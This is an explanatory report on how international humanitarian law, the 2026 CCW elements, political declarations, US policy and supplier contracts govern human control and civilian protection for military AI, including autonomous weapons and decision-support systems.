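# International standards on human control, targeting and civilian protection for AI in warfare

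## The law of war and the kinds of military AI it covers

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, is the body of treaties and customary rules that limit how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It has no rules written specifically for artificial intelligence, but it applies to AI because it governs every means and method of warfare. The states that debate the subject at the United Nations agree that IHL applies, but they disagree about what it requires of the people who use AI to find, choose or attack targets, and about whether the world also needs new rules.

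A commander must decide whether to strike a bus that carried soldiers in the morning but is carrying civilians again by the afternoon. The commander may not know about the change. This example is adapted from the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation mandated by states through the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict.

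AI can enter this decision at six points. Software can find the bus by combining satellite images, sensor data, social media posts and phone signals, and flagging a vehicle that moves with troops. A model can identify it by classifying it as a military transport or matching it to the vehicle in the morning's footage. A ranking program can then place it on a list of proposed targets. Another tool can suggest a weapon and estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. According to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025, some states already compute such estimates, and commanders use them as one source of information among several. At the moment of engagement, either a person fires at the bus or a weapon that someone launched earlier selects it. Afterwards, software can assess the damage by comparing images from before and after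 the strike, and that assessment may determine whether a second strike follows.

Mistakes carry over from one stage to the next. If the identification relies on footage from that morning, so do the ranking and the casualty estimate. An officer at the end of the chain may check everything else carefully and still miss what has changed since the footage was taken. The ICRC warns of this problem where several systems feed a single decision.

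### The rules on attack

Additional Protocol I of 1977, formally the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, contains the governing rules, which are essentially distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Distinction is the basic rule. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets the first condition by its nature. A bus used by soldiers can meet it by its use,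 but no longer does once the soldiers have left for good. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, a house or a school, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not contributing to military action. Article 50 likewise requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt.

Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also bans indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. This ban matters for AI because a weapon may be accurate on a test range and still behave unpredictably in a town.

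Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are close by. Suppose the soldiers are still on the bus, and the bus has stopped beside a market. Article 51 forbids the attack if the expected deaths, injuries and damage among civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and a casualty estimate from software supplies at best one side of that comparison. The test depends on what the attacker could expect when deciding, so a reckless decision can be a violation even if civilians happen to escape harm, and a bad outcome does not by itself prove one.

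Precautions are the practical duties that make the other two rules work. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and it places specific duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective
- choose means and methods of attack that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm
- refrain from an attack if they expect disproportionate harm.

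The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The attacker must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that can be attacked with the least danger to civilians. For the bus, this means looking again before firing, perhaps waiting for an empty stretch of road, and keeping a way to call off the strike.

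Additional Protocol I binds the states that have ratified it, in conflicts between states and in certain wars of national liberation. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Several of the armed forces that matter most here are therefore outside the treaty, but they are still bound by customary law, which grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The ICRC notes in its legal casebook that customary rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in parallel with the Protocol, for civil wars as well as wars between states. For instance, the aid organisation Diakonia points out that the duty to take precautions is Rule 15 in the ICRC's study of customary law. A state outside the Protocol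 can still contest whether a particular detail of the treaty text has become custom.

The Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, supplements both treaty and custom. In the Protocol's version, Article 1(2), people whom no treaty rule covers are still protected by the general principles of international law, which rest on custom, on humanity and on "the dictates of public conscience". Conduct is therefore not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. Lawyers have long disagreed about how much further the clause goes. Some treat it as a guide to interpreting other rules, while others think it could itself be a ground for a prohibition. The second reading would make the clause far more important for a technology that no treaty names.

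### Four uses of AI

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A person still makes decisions, but earlier and in more general terms, by setting the type of target, the area and the duration. Someone who launches such a weapon against "military transport vehicles" does not choose the specific vehicle it hits, such as a particular bus, and may never learn which one it was.

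A decision-support system proposes, ranks or describes targets or courses of action, and a person decides whether to attack. These systems are already among the most widespread military uses of AI. The ICRC worries that the person may become a "human rubber stamp" who launches an attack solely on the system's output. Used with care, the same tools could help civilians, for example by alerting troops to people nearby or recognising the emblems that mark protected buildings.

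AI cyber tools find weaknesses in software and networks, develop ways to exploit them, and can carry out attacks or defend against them with little human involvement. Their effects can spread through connected systems into civilian infrastructure. AI information tools produce and spread text, sound, images and video. The harm comes from what people then believe or do, such as attacking a group or staying away from an aid station.

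The rules on attack apply differently to cyber tools and information tools, which the ICRC's submission groups together. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". It is hard to say whether a cyber operation that shuts down a power grid without breaking anything is an act of violence. A fabricated video is normally not an act of violence, so most of the rules above do not apply to it, although Article 51 forbids threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians.

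Military AI has uses beyond these four. A separate ICRC explainer also lists logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. A software update or a change in doctrine can turn an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one, and a decision-support system whose operator approves each target within seconds may differ little in practice from an autonomous weapon.

### Why human control is the central question

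The software has no legal duties in any of these uses. IHL imposes its obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", in the words of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The draft adds that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

The duties in Articles 51, 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I depend on facts at the time of the attack, such as who is on a bus and who is standing next to it. A person can perform these duties only if they know enough of those facts and have enough influence over the result. AI can weaken both that knowledge and that influence. An autonomous weapon may strike hours after the last human decision, while a decision-support system may leave a person with the final say but no way to tell whether its recommendation is good. The legal question is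 therefore whether someone controls the system, meaning that they can foresee what it will do, limit it and stop it in time. The ICRC argues that if a weapon is so opaque that its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, the user lacks control over its effects and the weapon is indiscriminate by nature.

States disagree about whether the law itself requires human control. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC consider human control and judgement implicit requirements of IHL, whereas the United States regards them as useful guidance on how to comply. A serious argument for the American view is that Article 57 prescribes an analysis, and it seems odd to read the article as forbidding a machine from doing that analysis if it could one day do it better than a tired officer. But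 the article addresses "those who plan or decide", and even on the permissive reading somebody needs grounds for deciding that the machine is good enough for a particular task in a particular place. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how late, and how specifically, a human has to exercise judgement.

### Where states argue about it

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide on autonomous weapons by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has drafted texts on autonomous weapons since 2017, and in September 2026 it adopted a "set of elements of an instrument". In November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but its legal status is still unsettled (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and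 the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

All member states have a seat in the UN General Assembly, and a majority can pass a resolution, but its resolutions on these subjects are not binding. In December 2025 it voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to call for the elements to be completed "with a view to future negotiations". The ICRC has no vote in either forum. It drafts proposals and publishes interpretations of the law that governments take seriously and sometimes reject.

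The GGE deals only with autonomous weapons, so three of the four uses of AI are outside the treaty talks. The General Assembly has taken up other military AI under a separate resolution, which has so far led to informal exchanges among states, according to Bruun and colleagues.

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States and Russia, among others, say that existing law is enough. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, described in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the United States argues that autonomous weapons have not been shown to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious. It says that appropriate use of autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians compared with weapons that lack it, so a treaty that hampers such innovation would work against its own humanitarian purpose. It adds that non-binding rules would be quicker to adopt and update,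 and would not create a separate legal regime for the states that ratify. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that there were no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. The delegate accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control.

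On the other side, Austria told the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that some governments fear an accountability gap when a machine selects whom to kill, because IHL places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president warn that humanity is close to crossing a "moral red line", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

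The ICRC makes the most specific case. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also wants to limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

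Existing law already protects a bus that has returned to civilian use, so critics of that last proposal can fairly say that no rule is missing and that armed forces need to apply the ones they have. The ICRC replies that the general rule leaves each commander to judge whether an autonomous weapon can cope with targets whose status changes during the day, whereas a specific rule would exclude such targets before launch. The specific rule would also prohibit some lawful strikes, such as one on a bus carrying soldiers, unless a person selected the target.

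Neither side has settled the underlying factual question. The American claim concerns appropriate use and gives little indication of how often use will be appropriate. The ICRC's claim about weapons that target people is an expert judgement about foreseeable risk, not a measured error rate. Readers who expect armed forces to test their systems honestly and refrain from using them when in doubt will find existing law more adequate than readers who expect them to neglect precautions in combat.

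Whichever side is right, a person who has to judge a particular system can ask these questions, in this order:

1. Which treaties, customary rules and national policies bind the state that uses it?
2. Is it an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system, a cyber tool or an information tool, as the force actually uses it?
3. Did the state review its legality and test it in realistic conditions before use, and again after any significant change?
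4. Who can limit, supervise and stop it, and do they have the time and knowledge to do so?
5. How does someone verify each target, or each type of target, and what happens when there is doubt?
6. Who estimates the expected harm to civilians, including harm from the loss of power, water or medical care, and who decides whether it is excessive?
7. If the system works through computer networks or information, which of these rules still apply?
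8. When something goes wrong, who investigates, and which people and which state answer for it?

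## Which standards bind which states

Two armies can buy the same weapon from the same factory and owe different duties when they use it. One government may have ratified a treaty that the other refused, or promised at a summit to do more than the law demands. To find out what applies to a particular state, look in five places:

1. Treaties it has ratified. For military AI the main one is Additional Protocol I, followed by the CCW and its protocols. States sometimes attach reservations when they join, so read those too. Switzerland keeps the official records for Protocol I, and the UN Secretary-General keeps them for the CCW.
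2. Customary law, which also binds states outside a treaty. A government that objected openly and consistently while a rule was forming can claim an exemption, though that is hard to sustain against the basic rules on protecting civilians.
3. Political commitments, meaning the declarations, summit texts and UN resolutions that the government has supported. A state that ignores one breaks a promise but not the law.
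4. National policy. Directives, manuals and rules of engagement bind a state's own forces through the chain of command. They can be stricter than international law, and the government can usually rewrite them without asking anyone abroad.
5. Contract terms. A company that supplies an AI model may forbid certain uses of it. The terms bind only the company and its customer.

International law consists of the first two. The third is easy to mistake for law, because summit texts borrow the vocabulary of treaties.

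### The documents that governments cite

None of the documents below is a treaty, and none creates a new legal duty about how to fight.

| Document | Legal force | Supporters | Central demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles (2019) | Political; restate some existing law | CCW parties, by consensus | People stay responsible for decisions to use weapons |
| The 2026 elements | Political; "must" refers to existing law, at least on Turkey's reading | GGE, by consensus | Use autonomous weapons only within IHL, with control and human judgement |
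| General Assembly resolutions 79/239 (2024) and 80/58 (2025) | Recommendations | 167 for, 5 against and 5 abstentions on the second; the US and Russia opposed it | States should discuss military AI beyond autonomous weapons |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Political pledge | The US and more than 50 others, without China or Russia | Review, test and supervise military AI, and be able to switch it off |
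| REAIM Call to Action (2023) | Political pledge | More than 50 states, including the US and China | Use military AI responsibly and within international law |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) | Political pledge | More than 60 states, including the US but not China | Turn general principles into 20 actions |
| REAIM Pathways to Action (2026) | Political invitation | 45 states by July 2026, without the US or China | Build the principles into testing, training, command and record-keeping |

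The 2019 principles have the broadest support but the least detail. The CCW parties endorsed them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, so the United States, Russia and China have all accepted that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Under the principles, the right kind of human involvement also depends on the context, which gives each government considerable discretion.

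General Assembly resolution 79/239 asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, such as decision-support systems. Only 31 member states submitted views, compared with 73 that had responded to a similar request about autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have thought less about the wider subject. The Netherlands and South Korea then sponsored resolution 80/58, which scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against the resolution.

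The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It asks governments to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train operators, test systems for defined tasks, and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate them. It applies to military AI in general, including targeting software and drones. It has no inspectors or complaints procedure.

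REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Its texts have become more practical but have lost support. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the outcome document, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Others joined later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. It was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed, according to the Singapore research school RSIS (2026).

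The A Coruña text is still worth consulting for the states on that list, since it is specific about matters that treaties don't address. REAIM (2026) asks governments to keep audit trails, report incidents, set up clear procedures for investigations and put trainees through a familiarisation phase before operational use. It also says decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, and it lists fatigue and training among the factors that determine how much human involvement is appropriate. But the document only invites "all stakeholders, as applicable" to do this, and several of its paragraphs ask them only to "consider" or "encourage" something. No court could convict anyone for breaking it, though critics can fairly cite it against a signatory that keeps no records of its AI-assisted strikes.

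Pakistan and Turkey are on the Spanish list but are not parties to Additional Protocol I. A government that avoids treaty obligations may still make political commitments, and the reverse also happens, so neither list can be used in place of the other.

### "Must" and "should" in the 2026 elements

The 2026 elements are harder to classify because they contain the word "must". On 4 September 2026, a few hours before the GGE adopted the text, Turkey's delegate put on record that "must" was intended to reflect existing obligations and applied to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. The delegate gave paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 as examples, using the numbering of the text then under discussion. Paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft contained what the ICRC describes as the prohibitions, so Turkey's reading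 extends to the strongest parts of the document.

Turkey went further, saying that its acceptance of the wording was not an admission that the paragraphs state customary law. It also said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. It called the text a "technical reference".

On this reading, a "must" in the elements binds a state only if it restates a rule that already binds that state, through a treaty the state has ratified or through custom. A "must" that restates the ban on attacking civilians binds every state, because the ban is customary law. One that restates a rule found only in Additional Protocol I binds only the parties to the Protocol. One that restates no existing rule is a political statement.

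"Should" marks a recommendation. A state does not break the law merely by ignoring one, but the recommendation may still affect whether an attack is judged lawful. Suppose a commander skipped a check that the elements recommend, and an investigator later asks whether the attack involved all feasible precautions. The commander will struggle to argue that the check was impractical when their own government had joined in recommending it to everyone.

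The choice between the two verbs was partly the result of bargaining. An earlier draft introduced a group of safeguards, including legal reviews, with the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations". In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the GGE to delete those words, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already obliges its parties to review new weapons. By September, Turkey's list of "must" paragraphs included the one on legal reviews.

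Turkey has a strong case when it denies that the elements create new duties. The GGE's mandate was to draft elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument, and a text written on those terms cannot simply become a treaty. Turkey's other claim, that the wording does not show what customary law already requires, is disputable. Custom rests partly on what states believe the law requires, so an opposing lawyer would argue that a "must" adopted by consensus is evidence of such a belief. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the GGE, described the result as including "a requirement" of control and human judgement, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey's statement protects it against that argument. The statement gives less protection to governments that stayed silent, although their silence does not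 prove that they disagreed with Turkey.

In November 2026, the CCW parties agreed to work on an instrument. If it becomes a protocol, it will bind the states that choose to join it.

### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The United States and China have no treaty on military AI, but they have made two statements on the subject at head-of-state level, one of them in writing.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published summaries of the meeting. It is a political statement with no means of verification. It applies only to the decision itself, so it does not cover AI that processes early-warning data or recommends a response to a president, as long as a human gives the order.

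Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the REAIM Blueprint for Action, mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to the legal website Just Security. The Blueprint's wording was broader than the Lima statement's because it also covered actions that inform or carry out a nuclear decision. That may explain why China refused the Blueprint and accepted the Lima statement, though it may simply have preferred to deal with the United States alone.

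The second statement dates from November 2026, when President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). No written text released after the talks contains the agreement.

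Without a text, it is hard to say what the two leaders accepted. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes an understanding about "major" military decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. An understanding about every military decision would cover software that ranks targets, while one about major decisions might not. "Involve" is just as vague, since it could mean that a person approves each strike or that a person wrote the instructions a month earlier. International law lets states bind themselves orally, but someone would have to prove what the leaders said and that they meant it as a legal promise. One minister's account to journalists is not enough. For now, the Shenzhen understanding is a reason to ask both governments questions, but nobody can use it to assess a weapon.

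### Directive 3000.09 and its missing successor

The most detailed rules on autonomous weapons for American forces are in a national policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The 2012 version already required sufficient operator training, as *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* points out.

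The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot. It binds the department's personnel, but foreign governments and the families of people killed in strikes cannot enforce it.

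On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews of it. The update is to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum contains no instruction to keep or drop the directive's phrase about human judgement. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action, a definition a force could meet by correcting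 a weapon after its first bad strike.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September, a day before the GGE adopted its elements in Geneva. The new directive had still not appeared in late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary by China's Xinhua news agency of a *Washington Post* investigation. The investigation found that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble safeguards that American and Russian diplomats had just removed from the UN text. The new directive still seems not to have been published by early December. The 2023 directive is therefore still the published American standard, but anyone relying on it may want to check whether the department has replaced it. The public record may be incomplete, because the memorandum called for a classified annex.

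The administration justifies the rewrite by arguing that earlier rules slowed adoption while rivals deployed autonomous systems with little regard for oversight, and that AI can spare civilians by making operations more precise. Whether the new directive fits that argument will depend on what replaces the current approvals. A faster review by the same senior officials would change only the procedure, but removing the review would leave the general law of war as the main restraint, and the United States holds that this law does not itself require human control.

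### Limits in company contracts

Armed forces now buy much of their AI from companies that also sell it to the public and usually publish rules on acceptable use. A military contract can adopt, relax or replace those rules. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

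Earlier in the year Anthropic, which supplies the Claude models, had refused the Pentagon's terms. It wanted its contract to exclude the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

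NSPM-11 followed in June. It requires the security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. This requirement also covers the companies' work as subcontractors. An agency can grant a waiver for up to a year if national security requires it.

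The introduction to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, in which Nguyen and Horowitz appear, describes the memorandum's rule on preventing use as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use, and as largely a response to the Anthropic case. That is a natural reading, but the memorandum's wording leaves some doubt. A company that can switch off a model during an operation plainly has the power the memorandum forbids, but one that negotiates a written limit in advance and has no technical means of enforcing it may not. Agencies will have to decide whether such a limit counts as preventing use.

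The government has a good argument against limits set by companies. Voters can remove a president but not a software supplier, and a commander may lose soldiers if a company cuts off a system mid-battle because it disapproves. The argument for company limits is that the supplier often knows best where its model fails. Both arguments can be right, which suggests a contract that states the model's tested limits but gives the company no way to shut the system off.

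Contract limits are weak protection for civilians. If an army breaks one, the company can cancel or sue, but the people harmed have no claim under the contract. A strike can also comply with the contract and still violate IHL. Outsiders seldom see the terms, so a published acceptable-use policy is poor evidence of what a military customer has agreed to.

### The same drone in two armies

Suppose the Dutch and Turkish armed forces each plan to buy the same drone, which can search an area and attack radar vehicles without further human input. The Netherlands is a party to Additional Protocol I and Turkey is not. Both belong to the CCW and endorsed the A Coruña text.

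| Duty | Netherlands | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Review the drone's legality before adopting it | Yes, under Article 36 | Not under the Protocol; states and lawyers dispute whether custom requires it |
| Attack only military objectives | Yes, under treaty and custom | Yes, under custom |
| Refrain from disproportionate attacks | Yes, under treaty and custom | Yes, under custom |
| Take feasible precautions | Yes, under Article 57 and custom | Yes, under custom, though Turkey can contest details of Article 57 |
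| Presume that a normally civilian object is civilian in case of doubt | Yes, under Article 52 | Less certain; states dispute whether custom contains the same presumption |
| Keep human control as a separate legal duty | Disputed | Disputed; Turkey has recorded that the elements add no such standard |

The clearest difference comes before anyone uses the drone. Dutch officials must decide whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances, and skipping this review breaches the treaty even if the drone never flies. Turkey's statement says that each state will conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations. The A Coruña text does not remove this difference, because its paragraph on legal reviews also refers to each state's obligations and national procedures. Turkey still has a practical reason to check, since customary law forbids weapons that cannot distinguish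 between civilians and soldiers, and Turkey would be responsible for using one.

In combat, the two sets of duties are nearly the same. Suppose the drone's software flags a van with a mast on its roof, parked beside a farmhouse, that could be a mobile radar or belong to a television station. Both armies must do what is feasible to find out, and neither may attack if it concludes that the van is civilian. If doubt remains, the Dutch must apply the presumption in Article 52. A Turkish commander could argue that customary law requires only a reasonable judgement based on the available information. That argument matters most for autonomous weapons, because someone must decide in advance how certain the software has to be before it fires.

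Whether a state must follow Additional Protocol I in a war also depends on its enemy. Under Article 96, the Protocol applies between its parties, and towards a state outside it only if that state accepts and applies its rules. If the Netherlands fought a state outside the Protocol, the articles on attack might not formally apply between them, and Dutch forces would instead owe that enemy's civilians the duties in customary law. Article 36 applies regardless of the enemy, even in peacetime, from the moment the Dutch begin to study or acquire the drone.

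## Deciding whether a system is an autonomous weapon

The drone that the Dutch and Turkish forces want to buy searches an area and attacks radar vehicles on its own, so it sounds like an autonomous weapon. Paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements is the closest thing to an agreed test. It covers weapons and the technology that works with them, if together they can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results while nobody operating the system intervenes.

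The GGE calls its description of an autonomous weapon a "characterization" rather than a definition. Pakistan's delegate told the group on 31 August that the characterization does not prohibit, permit or require anything, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It only determines which systems the other elements apply to.

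The wording changed a good deal between the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 and the text the group adopted in September 2026. The table compares the two versions.

| Part of the test | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | "functionally integrated" | "operating together" | Wider, though the chair says unchanged |
| Ability | "can" | "capable of" | Little or none |
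| Functions | Identify, select and engage | The same three | None |
| Deadly result | No such condition | "in a way that results in loss of life" | Narrower |
| Human role | No intervention "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by a person "operating the system" | Unclear |
| Targets that people chose | No exception | Exception for a specific target or group | Narrower |

### What counts as the system, and what it must be able to do

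In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari uses a weather station to explain why the first change matters. A missile battery may use the station's data but can fire without it, so the station was not "functionally integrated" with the battery and the older drafts left it out. Components that merely operate together can be much more loosely connected. In a military network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, another may confirm it and a launcher elsewhere may fire, and these roles can change between attacks. Sari points out that a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can send data to one, and some states might then have to include it in a legal review.

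The chair said that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids a term that delegations understood differently, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session on 31 August. Israel had complained that the earlier term, "functionally integrated", was too broad because it could include outside sources of information. Russia and Pakistan mainly wanted to ensure that the paragraph covered weapons whose parts are in separate units. Australia said the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that supply information to an autonomous weapon.

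Sari's argument is stronger on the wording alone, because in ordinary English a weather station and a missile battery do operate together. To stay close to the chair's meaning, a reviewer can ask whether the weapon could still find, choose and attack targets without the component.

Just before the adoption on 4 September, the chair put on record that the next phrase, "capable of", applies to everything after it, and that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters, according to the United Nations transcript. India and Israel had preferred "designed to". China wanted to cover only systems designed primarily to kill people. It gave the example of a device that marks or lights up targets and might kill someone in extreme circumstances. The chair answered that the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun had turned out to be a very effective anti-tank weapon. Norway added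 that intent is hard to prove and that most weapons are designed for a physical effect, which people then use for different purposes. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon outside paragraph 25 by describing it as a weapon against equipment.

The system must be able to perform all three functions. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair put "identify" back into the text in December 2025. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore were among the states that wanted all three, and warned that the group might otherwise end up discussing guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so the extra word could only narrow the scope. South Africa later proposed "positively identify". Norway objected that this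 would leave out weapons too crude to identify anything reliably, which are the most worrying ones.

The phrase about human intervention has had less attention. The December draft tied the absence of human intervention to the three functions, whereas the adopted text refers only to a person operating the system. A government could now argue that someone who steers a drone has intervened, even if they play no part in its targeting. That reading is strained because the sentence is about targeting, but the December wording would have ruled it out.

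### The dispute over "lethal"

According to Bruun and colleagues, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal", which is in the group's title and mandate. Most states wanted to delete it. They argued, as Stop Killer Robots does, that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it. They also feared the word would create a loophole, since the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death, and protects their property too. Panama's delegate asked whether the text would exclude a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb but not their life.

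The chair first defined "lethal" as "the capacity to cause death to a person", in a draft quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By December he had removed the definition and kept only a clarification, now sub-paragraph (b), that a system is still covered when someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects.

When the argument resumed in the final week, the United States, India, Israel and South Korea supported adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence. Russia wanted "causing death to a person", then offered "with lethal consequences" as a compromise. Brazil suggested "physical force" and Switzerland just "force". The chair resisted any wording about results, because nobody knows the result until the weapon has fired. On 3 September he asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 alone for now because it might still change, according to that day's United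 Nations transcript. The text adopted the following evening still describes a result.

The chair's reading of "capable of" avoids his own objection. If those words also govern "in a way that results in loss of life", the weapon must be able to kill but need not kill anyone in a given use. On that reading, the new condition excludes very little, perhaps jammers and drones that catch other drones in nets, because nearly anything that carries explosives can kill. Without that reading, a government could claim that a missile for destroying radars falls outside the characterisation because its purpose is to destroy equipment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts the characterisation among the positive elements of the final report, although it says the report does not fully reflect the group's progress.

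### Who chose the target

Under sub-paragraph (a), a system stays covered even if a human being has programmed a set of potential targets, or their characteristics, into it. There is an exception for attacks in which the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target, or the "specific group of targets". The December draft had a version of this rule but not the exception. Norway called the narrower text a marked step back, but accepted it because some governments wanted to keep familiar weapons out.

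Pakistan pointed out that soldiers usually define groups by their characteristics, so the word "group" could make the exception so broad that the rule would have little effect. Switzerland gave the example of a group made up of all tanks in a populated area over an extended period. The ICRC and several states wanted to write "group of specific targets" instead, so that each target in the group would have to be specific.

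The chair kept his word order but recorded what he meant by it. A specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets within which the machine selects what to attack. An officer who picks out the four tanks parked behind a particular barn has chosen a specific group, but one who enters only "tanks" has not. This explanation is not part of the paragraph, but no delegation objected when the chair invited comments, and a state that joined the consensus that evening will struggle to argue for the opposite reading.

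Time is a harder problem. Brazil observed that a munition aimed at a specific target might search for it for hours or even days, while the circumstances that justified the attack change. It wanted the exception to apply only if people also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. The chair proposed adding "and the moment of engagement". Singapore objected that nobody can fix in advance exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target. Turkey objected that the extra condition would make loitering munitions and fire-and-forget weapons count as autonomous weapons even when people had chosen their targets. The United States proposed "the timing of the attack" instead.

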